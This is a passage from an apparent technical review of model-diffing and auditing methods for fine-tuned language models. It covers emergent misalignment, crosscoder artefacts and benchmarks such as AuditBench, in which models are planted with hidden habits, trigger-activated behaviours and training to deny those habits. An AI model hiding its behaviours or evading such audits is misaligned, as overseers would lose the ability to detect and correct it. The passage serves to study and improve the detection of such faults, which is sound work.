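The effect varies across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 models with publicly available weights on insecure or secure code, running each experiment twice. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were consistently more misaligned after training on the insecure code. Three others were affected in one of the two runs.

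In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. Stopping early would have avoided the misalignment in five of seven runs while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Early stopping worked less well for models trained on bad medical advice, because all 12 became misaligned, usually early in training. Some of the test questions concerned people's safety, so harmful answers to those questions were closer to what the training data taught.

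Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent after, the rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 points, a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on harmless answers to the same questions barely shifted. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary error.

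Their results also show that a comparison can easily miss harm. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked, but it produced a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination. Wang and colleagues found something similar in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0 per cent for misalignment on the main 44 questions but were more deceptive in other tests. The toxic persona feature was more active than usual in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat, so examining a model's internal activity may sometimes reveal a problem that its answers don't, although in this case the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

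Some researchers doubt that fine-tuning activates a villainous persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly a model represented each test question and the training data before fine-tuning. The more similar the representations were, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 experiments, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. When the researchers instead told a model to act evil, distance made no difference. Rewriting the training data in a different format while keeping the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

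The correlation probably overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from each model's best-performing layer. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Such predictions could become a counterpart to impact analysis in code, which traces what else a change might affect.

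Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support the persona explanation. They found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and sarcasm, among others, in four models, and they traced the influential features to stories about villains in the kind of text used in pretraining. The two sides disagree about whether "persona" is a good description of what spreads, but on either account the original model helps determine where the harm appears.

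The effects of ordinary fine-tuning don't have to spread in this way. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes training with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other areas. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The penalty is like running regression tests during the edit instead of after it. As with those tests, someone has to choose which other behaviour to protect.

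### Why the same change can have different effects

A standard formula from calculus shows why a list of changed weights is not enough to predict what a model will do:

```
f(θ + Δ, x) ≈ f(θ, x) + ∇f(θ, x) · Δ
```

Here *x* is the input, such as a question, and *f* is a number that the model computes from it, such as the score of a possible answer. θ (theta) is the list of all the old model's weights, and Δ (delta) is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to them. ∇*f*(θ, *x*), called the gradient, lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying each entry in the gradient by the change in the same weight and adding up the results. So the new score is roughly the old score plus that sum. It is approximate because the gradient itself shifts as the weights change, which matters little if the changes are small.

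Take a model with just two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by both, so *f* = *a* × *b* × *x*. The gradient is then (*b* × *x*, *a* × *x*). Now make the same change to two versions of this model, adding 0.1 to *a* and subtracting 0.1 from *b*, and give both the input 2:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights θ = (*a*, *b*) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Old output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | (6, 2) | (2, 6) |
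| Effect of Δ = (0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Predicted new output | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Actual new output | 6.38 | 5.58 |

Before the change, models A and B behave identically, since both triple any input. Applying the same weight change Δ to each then raises A's output and lowers B's. An auditor who had the full list of changes and had seen every answer the old model gave still couldn't tell which way the output would move without knowing the old weights.

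The same is true when one weight doesn't change. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, the output rises by 0.6 in model A and by 0.2 in model B, because *b* is three times as large in A.

The formula also helps explain why training on one subject affects another. In model A, the gradient for any input is (3*x*, *x*), so a small change that raises the output for 2 also raises it for every other positive number. A language model has far more weights and can keep subjects apart much better, but it still uses many of the same weights for code and questions about money. Training that makes insecure code more likely will also affect any other answer whose gradient points in a similar direction.

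None of this shows that a particular change will do harm, and the approximation may be poor after long training. The results from Domingues and colleagues don't directly test it, because fine-tuning on the same data produces a different Δ in each model.

### What "unchanged" means in a model

Ordinary fine-tuning may change almost every weight in a model. Researchers often avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an adapter, but the rest of the model's behaviour can still change. A single adapter of the simplest kind can cause emergent misalignment, because answers on every subject pass through it.

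The weights an update leaves untouched may still matter in some cases. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B barely shifted because, in 48 of its 64 layers, their adapter couldn't reach the parts that combine information from different words. They didn't test this explanation, and relying on untouched weights as a safeguard would be risky.

For a model, knowledge or behaviour is better called unchanged if both the old and new versions have it. A model trained on bad car advice can still write about villains, but it now uses that ability in different situations. It is hard to establish that something is unchanged in this sense, because two models that give matching answers to 44 questions may differ on the next.

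Dependence on the old weights is too broad a test for an interaction fault. By the formula, everything that fine-tuning does depends on those weights, including the improvements developers want, so every fault in a fine-tuned model would qualify. A closer match to the shop's crash would be a change that a careful reviewer could reasonably approve and that does harm only because of something the old model retained.

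The insecure-code experiments don't meet that standard, because the training data was visibly bad. They look more like a bug added to code that the whole program uses. A reviewer who understood security would have rejected the data, but probably wouldn't have guessed how far the damage would spread. The GPT-4o update is a better match if OpenAI is right that the combination of changes caused the flattery, and a worse one if the feedback signal alone was enough to cause it.

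The closest match is an experiment by Wang and colleagues on an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request without refusing. Even before fine-tuning, 7 per cent of its answers to the test questions counted as misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an everyday problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written answers, or on examples of cheating at coding tasks, raised the rate as much as threefold. The misaligned answers were mostly the same kinds as before. In the ordinary GPT-4o, the human-written answers caused almost no misalignment unless the model also became incoherent.

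A reviewer could have read all the harmless answers and found nothing to object to. Unlike `average_price`, which had never failed before the change, this model already gave dangerous advice before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it more common. Testing the old model would have revealed the problem, but a comparison that looked only for new kinds of behaviour could have missed it. Wang and colleagues don't know whether other models with small flaws would react the same way.

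## Crosscoders: when the comparison tool reports false differences

Researchers use tools such as crosscoders to infer which concepts changed between two models, because a list of changed weights is little help in predicting how a model will behave. But in one comparison of a base model with its chat version, about two-thirds of the concepts that a standard crosscoder marked as new were already in the base model. Later designs avoid most of these mistakes, but those most sensitive to small changes can reintroduce false differences. These more sensitive designs also direct attention away from concepts that both models share, where an inherited fault would be.

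### How a crosscoder learns

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once, with one list of features for both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) and used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model.

Training works like this:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record each model's activity at one layer. For each word or part of a word, this gives a list of numbers *a* from the base model and a list *b* from the chat model.
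2. The crosscoder combines the two lists to calculate one strength, *f*, for each feature. Most strengths are zero.
3. Each feature has two directions, one for each model. A direction is a list of numbers that the feature adds to that model's activity. The crosscoder multiplies the directions by the strengths and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of *a* and another of *b*.
4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to reduce a score called the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

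The standard loss is:

```
loss = |a − reconstruction of a|² + |b − reconstruction of b|²
       + λ × sum over all features of f × (|d_a| + |d_b|)
```

The first line measures how far the reconstructions are from the real activity. The second line penalizes the use of features. In it, |*d_a*| and |*d_b*| are the lengths of a feature's two directions, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. Without this penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of features for every word, which would be hard for people to interpret.

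Crosscoder training doesn't specify which concepts the models share, so researchers infer this afterward by comparing the lengths of each feature's two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the feature contributes only to the chat model's activity, and researchers call it exclusive to the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels a feature "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and "shared" if the shorter direction is at least four-fifths as long as the other.

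### Two ways an old concept can look new

The base direction should have zero length if the concept is missing from the base model. But Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can also remove the direction when the concept is there.

The first, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept of apologising has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.3. Reproducing the concept in the base model would remove a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, but add 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, to the penalty. Leaving it out gives a lower loss, so training shrinks the base model's direction for the concept to zero.

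The second, latent decoupling, can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. (Minder and colleagues call features "latents".) Suppose both models represent apologising in the same way, with a strength and length of 1, but use it in slightly different texts. In a small sample, both use it in eight texts, only the chat model uses it in two others, and only the base model uses it in another two. An accurate crosscoder would have a shared feature for the eight texts and an exclusive feature for each pair. But it could also do without the shared feature:

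| | With a shared feature | Without a shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed | 3 | 2 |
| Times a feature is active | 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Penalty, divided by λ | 8 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The loss is the same either way, and the version without a shared feature leaves the crosscoder room to represent something else. An apology feature would then appear exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model used the same concept in eight of the ten texts where that feature was active. An auditor might wrongly conclude that chat training had taught the model to apologise.

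Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs like this in a real crosscoder, each with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different texts. Those pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, but the concept isn't new.

### Checking the labels

The crosscoder with these pairs compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of its 73,728 features, 3,176 were labelled chat-only. To check those labels, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction and strengths that best fits the base model's activity, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means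 it is equally present in both.

In the apology example, the ratio is 0.8 because the concept is present in the base model in eight of the ten texts where the chat-only feature is active. Repeating the calculation separately on the base model's reconstruction and on the remaining error shows which failure occurred. The concept appears in the reconstruction under latent decoupling, because a base-only feature supplies it, and in the error under complete shrinkage.

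Minder and colleagues counted 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features as false because their ratio was above 0.6. That cut-off is lenient, since a concept half as present in the base model as in the chat model would still pass as new. With a cut-off of 0.2, only 13 features would have passed. The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison used the same kind of penalty, so its count of exclusive concepts may also be too high.

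The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 per word or part of a word, and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking a direction no longer reduces a penalty, and splitting a concept in two wastes the limited places for active features. In the apology example, the split version would use 20 places instead of 12.

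Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many of the features labelled exclusive to the newer model were mislabelled.

| Newer model | Standard crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
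| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 235 of 246 (96%) | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98%) | 0 of 0 |

A short list with few false differences can still leave out many real ones. The paper gives the BatchTopK crosscoder a false rate of 0.0 per cent in the last two rows because it labelled nothing as new there. Sometimes there was something to find. In the medical comparison, 13 features had ratios below 0.2, but their base directions were too long for the label. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 features passed the same strict test, so at least 167 of them were not among the 134 labelled chat-only.

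Latent Scaling is the researchers' own test, so they also checked whether the features affected the model's predictions. They added groups of features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. For BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 features whose chat directions were longest relative to their base directions, and ranked them by that relative length. At the start of a reply, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, ranking features this way did not pick out the important ones. This is good evidence that the labels mean more under BatchTopK. Many of the features also made sense as products of chat training, such as one that responds to false statements by the user and another that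 responds to questions about the model's own feelings.

### Making room for small changes

BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK would select it over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even if the exclusive feature represents the change an auditor is looking for. The researchers tried selecting features separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features but also more latent decoupling.

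Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already noticed this competition. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary update from 2025, they found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in activity with artificial data, but only when the crosscoder had too few features to represent everything. Their explanation is that an exclusive feature helps with only one model, so it has to represent several things to be worth including.

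They responded by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and cutting the penalty on those features to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. Once the reserved features accounted for more of the shared activity, most of the exclusive features became easier to interpret. In a test on a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to the behaviour the researchers expected. This shows that the features were relevant, but it doesn't show whether the concepts were missing from the comparison model, which Latent Scaling measures.

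*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's activity only slightly and in few situations. Such changes barely affect the reconstruction error, so training does little to make an ordinary crosscoder represent them. The Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss that measures how well it reproduces the difference between the two models' activity, *b* − *a*. It reserves a fifth of its features for shared concepts and leaves those features out of this term. The training text also includes replies written by each model, which both models then read, to make the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

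Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as believing a false fact. For each model, they took the three features that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned version, steered the model with each, and looked at the texts that activated each most. They found a feature connected to the quirk in all ten models. Reserving shared features, as Anthropic had done, worked for six models, and plain BatchTopK worked for four or five (the paper gives both figures).

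The paper describes this result as a false-positive rate of zero, but the figure counts models in which a method found nothing, which are misses. In most cases, only the first of the three features had a systematic effect when the researchers steered with it. The other two may have been actual false positives, or real differences that didn't affect the behaviour being tested.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no feature came close to looking exclusive to one copy. The check was useful because a tool designed to find small differences might report false ones. But it was an easy test, since identical models have identical activity, so the difference to reproduce is always zero. Mistakes like the one in the apology example arise when the two models do differ and the crosscoder has to identify how.

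Steering with some of the features also worked on the base model. One of the fine-tuned models had learned that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model correctly disagreed, but steering it with the feature made it agree. Kassem and colleagues interpret a similar result for models trained on harmful advice as a sign that the base model already had the capability but didn't normally use it, much like the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. This isn't conclusive, because steering can force a model into states it would never reach by itself. If they are right, a feature that looks specific to fine-tuning can be partly inherited from the base model.

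### Comparing unrelated models

Crosscoders can also compare models that aren't versions of each other. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for this purpose, which divides the features into fixed groups before training (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026). When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5 per cent of 131,072 features for each model and left the other 90 per cent shared. A feature reserved for one model can't help reconstruct the other's activity.

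The number of features labelled exclusive, 6,553 for each model, was therefore set in advance rather than measured. It would have been the same even if the two models had been identical, although some features might then have gone unused.

On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than other crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. With real models, it found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature on 30 prompts had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B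 that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

The results also depended partly on chance. In three training runs of the Llama and Qwen crosscoder, each from a different random starting point, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 602 of the exclusive features in the Llama and Qwen comparison as possibly related to harm. Most concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, which often appeared among both models' exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw this as a sign of false positives, since both models refuse similar requests. Only five features from this comparison appeared in their main results. They recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by other tests.

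Jiralerspong and Bricken also gave features an exclusivity score. They trained a separate tool to translate activity directly from one model to the other, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. If the effects had nothing in common, the feature got the top score of 5. All the political features scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years. Qwen can presumably discuss winter weather, even though the weather feature was exclusive to Llama. They acknowledge that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept, so an auditor needs a different test to find out what one model can do that another can't.

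### When a text diff is confusing

Text diffs can also make old material look new. If a programmer moves `average_price` to another part of its file without editing it, the diff marks its three lines as removed from one place and added in another. A hurried reviewer might think the function is new. The base-only and chat-only apology features are a similar case. Minder and colleagues found their 109 pairs much as a reviewer would spot moved code, by looking for matches between apparently removed and apparently added features.

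The reviewer can settle the question by comparing the six lines. However confusing the diff is about the programmer's intentions, it records every changed line, so applying it to the old version produces exactly the new one.

An auditor who checked every feature on a crosscoder's list could still miss a good deal of what chat training had changed. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in the two models' activity, but some of what it missed mattered. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the base model's activity with the corresponding parts from the chat model. Over full replies, replacing the part the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than replacing the part it could. At the start of a reply, replacing the reconstructed part worked much better.

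### The concepts both models share

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* justifies reading only the differences on the grounds that what changed in fine-tuning "seems likely to capture most safety-relevant circuitry". This may be true of problems that fine-tuning creates, but a fault inherited from the base model is in both models, and a better crosscoder will more reliably put it among the shared features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 62,373 of the 73,728 features (85 per cent) were labelled shared.

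None of these papers examined shared features for faults that both models have. Minder and colleagues used them to show what Latent Scaling does with a concept that isn't new, and list not studying them further as a limitation. Kassem and colleagues excluded them when calculating differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a sample of them as a comparison group for their exclusivity score.

A feature counts as shared if its two directions have similar lengths, even if they point different ways. Among shared features, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked closely only at those whose directions differed, which often responded to a single word or a specific context. These features could help auditors find interaction faults, since the two models may use the same concept differently. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, about 39 per cent of shared features had directions that were less than closely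 aligned, so an auditor who skips the shared features may miss many changes.

Another experiment shows that shared features can be combined to steer a model towards bad behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and rebuilt it for Qwen from the ten shared features that matched it best. Steering with the rebuilt direction made Qwen flatter users too. They did this to check that the crosscoder had matched the two models' concepts correctly, and it doesn't show that either model flatters people without steering. But if both did, a list of exclusive features might not include any related to flattery.

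Auditors could start on the shared features with existing tools. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe having Claude explain every feature and flag those related to harm, but they report the number of flags only for the exclusive features. Flagging the shared features of a base model and its fine-tuned version would produce a list of places to look for inherited faults. Auditors would still have to test how the model behaves, because a feature for violence isn't itself a fault. A model needs the concept to refuse a violent request. This would mean auditing much of the old model as well as the changes, which would undo much of the reduction in work that made the comparison attractive.

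## Finding behaviours planted by fine-tuning

Researchers can test model diffing by fine-tuning a model to have an odd behaviour and checking whether an auditor finds it. In these tests, some methods found most of the planted behaviours, while others missed them or worked only on models trained in a particular way. But fine-tuning always introduces the behaviour, so the auditor can always compare the model with an earlier version that lacks it. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well these methods find faults that the old and new models share.

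### A benchmark of 56 models

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 habits, ranging from constant flattery to biases that appear only when certain subjects come up, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each habit in two ways, either by fine-tuning the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or by using 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the habit. They then trained each model not to admit to its habit, again in two ways, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

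The auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's habit. It succeeds if another AI model judges that at least one guess is right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best of 12 extra tools raised this to 58.0 per cent. With that tool, a second AI model writes many openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

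The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. None of the 12 tools compared a model with its original version.

### The strongest part of a weight change

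*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper by Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, adds that comparison. Its first method starts from the changed weights. A language model's weights form grids of numbers called matrices, and subtracting an old matrix from the new one gives the change. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into a sum of simpler parts, each with its own strength:

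```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |

 change     strength 4    strength 2
```

Here, the first part responds to the sum of two inputs and the second to their difference. The method adds only the strongest part of each matrix to the base model.

An earlier post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains why this might work. Most of the matrices it examined had one part much stronger than the others. The researchers guessed that this part held the habit and the weaker parts held the training not to admit it. Keeping only the strongest part would then produce a model that has the habit and talks about it freely. They acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect the habit to be separated from the training not to admit it in this way. *Watch the Weights* also links the strongest parts of a weight change to newly acquired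 behaviours.

The researchers asked each reduced model 15 questions that invited it to describe any unusual traits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. It identified the habit in 85 to 98 per cent of cases for models trained on documents, but in only 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on conversations.

The best tool in AuditBench had already succeeded in 87 and 83 per cent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, without needing the base model. Naphade and colleagues still describe their results on these models as a substantial improvement on earlier methods. One auditor, GPT-5, worked from a fixed set of answers, while the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, could ask follow-up questions, so it is hard to tell how much the comparison itself helped.

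The method may be weaker on the conversation-trained models because they rarely admitted to their habits even before they were trained not to confess. They did so 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the document-trained models. If the method works as intended, it returns a model to roughly that earlier state, which is little use if the model couldn't describe its habit then.

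AuditBench also suits a method that keeps only one part, because each model has only one planted habit. The researchers tried the method on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in how its answers were scored. Keeping only the strongest part revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of them. Real updates often change several things at once, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did, and an auditor wouldn't know how many parts to keep.

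### Amplifying differences in next-word scores

The second method doesn't look at the weights. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a score and usually choosing one of the highest. The method exaggerates the differences between two models' scores. In its simplest form, this looks like:

```
amplified score = new score + k × (new score − old score)
```

Suppose a sentence begins "Your plan is". The old model gives "reasonable" a score of 5 and "brilliant" a score of 1, while the new model gives them 5 and 2. The new model will still rarely write "brilliant", so an auditor who reads its answers may not notice that it has become more flattering. If *k* is 4, "reasonable" stays at 5 but "brilliant" rises to 6, and the flattery becomes obvious.

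Naphade and colleagues report that this worked about as well as the first method. It also worked without the base model when they used a reference prompted to behave safely.

The choice of reference matters for inherited faults. If the old model also scores "brilliant" at 2, the difference is zero and the amplified score stays at 2, however large *k* is. A reference that differs in instructions instead of training might not cancel out a shared fault. AuditBench can't show whether this is so, because all the planted habits came from fine-tuning.

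### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They call this Diff Interpretation Tuning. The first test worked like this:

1. The researchers made 4,760 small weight changes, each of which taught a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a certain code.
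2. They used 4,660 of these to train a single adapter. They added it to each altered model, asked what topic the model had been trained on, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct answer more likely.
3. They added the finished adapter to the other 100 altered models and asked the same question.

An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct topic. Answers from the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another AI model's guesses from 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The adapter's result is impressive because the habits barely showed in ordinary use. A second adapter learned to summarise the invented news stories a model had trained on, and scored 4.22.

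However, neither adapter worked on the other's models. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, about the same as using no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would therefore not know which adapter to use.

They also trained an adapter to report the code that set off each habit. It failed on all 100 held-out changes in each of the five models, which is no better than guessing. So in the first test, the auditor could learn that a model had a habit of mentioning basketball, but not when it would do so.

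The adapter works without access to the original model, but it still learns only about changes. All the altered models in its training came from the same original, so the features they shared couldn't help it tell which answer was correct for each model. Training therefore didn't teach it to report inherited faults. Goel and colleagues suggest that a larger version might be applied to the base model, to ask which of its behaviours its creators would find most concerning. That would audit the whole model, but they haven't tested it.

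### Comparing what two models write

The two methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compare models using only their answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one method, an AI model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and an AI model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables." In the other, a third model with a sparse autoencoder reads all the answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

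The study has five measures of a method's hypotheses, all scored by AI models:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of new answer pairs in which the behaviour appears |
| Accuracy | Share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model |
| Interestingness | Rating from 1 to 5 for how novel or surprising the hypothesis is |
| Abstraction level | Rating from 1 to 5 for how general the hypothesis is |
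| Acceptance rate | Share of hypotheses that hold up on the original answers |

Separating frequency from accuracy matters for rare faults. One tested model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100 per cent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of the 500 new pairs). A single score combining the two might make this hypothesis look weak, although it described the most important change.

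The two methods scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. Directly reading pairs of answers produced more general descriptions, while the sparse autoencoder tended to pick out particular words or symbols. Both found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

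But neither found the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a side effect of the fine-tuning. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model an occasion to make the assumption, and even in its answers to those, the assumption rarely showed. Comparing outputs can reveal only the differences that the prompts bring out.

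An auditor can try to get round this by choosing prompts as it goes. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions both models, forms hypotheses and tests them with further prompts. It was better at finding subtle changes, such as answers that were 10 per cent longer, than an agent with access to only one model. But it also missed the assumption about women in the same version of Gemma, and reported shorter, plainer answers instead.

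Google DeepMind attributes this failure to the test model, whose fine-tuning had changed so much else that the planted behaviour wasn't the most noticeable difference. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't entirely excuse the agent's failure, because a real update can also have many side effects, and the most serious may not be the easiest to see. Similarly, human reviewers at Microsoft sometimes commented on formatting but missed a security problem.

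The five measures wouldn't reveal such a miss, since they score only the hypotheses a method produces. They aren't detection rates, and neither is the share of review comments that concern defects. The researchers knew about this miss because they knew what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by looking inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, trained for example on false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the differences in internal activity over the first few words. The passages had nothing to do with baking, but when the researchers translated the baking model's average difference into a list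 of words, "Culinary" was near the top. Steering the model with this difference made it write text like its training data.

An AI agent with this information and up to five exchanges with the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. Without the information, an agent did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues treat these apparently strong results for model diffing as a warning about the test models. All the examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so the model can fit them better by keeping that subject constantly active. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers mixed the false documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic without any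 of the false facts. Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on an ordinary update. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that AuditBench may have this problem too.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters by planting the same harmless habits in seven ways. One was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military topics. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit would be easier to find.

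In the most realistic version, the researchers built the habit into part of a model's original post-training instead of adding a separate round of fine-tuning. Using a tool that answers questions about how a model's activity differs from its predecessor's, the auditor identified 10.8 per cent of these habits on average, compared with 41.1 per cent across all seven training methods. Mixing in unrelated text didn't reliably make habits harder to find, so it may not be enough to make a test realistic.

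These models had only about a billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. But the experiment shows that an auditor's success can depend on how researchers planted a habit, even when the models behave much the same.

### The old model is always clean

Even in the most realistic of these models, the planted habit is in the part that changed. Likewise, in the experiments with planted defects in code, the line to correct was in the material people were inspecting. The first assumption of a change-focused audit is that the old version was sound, and a test like this guarantees that the assumption holds for the planted habit.

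Models have faults that predate fine-tuning, but these can count as a distraction when an audit is scored. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that auditors may report real problems that Llama had before the fine-tuning, which makes it harder to decide whether an audit has succeeded.

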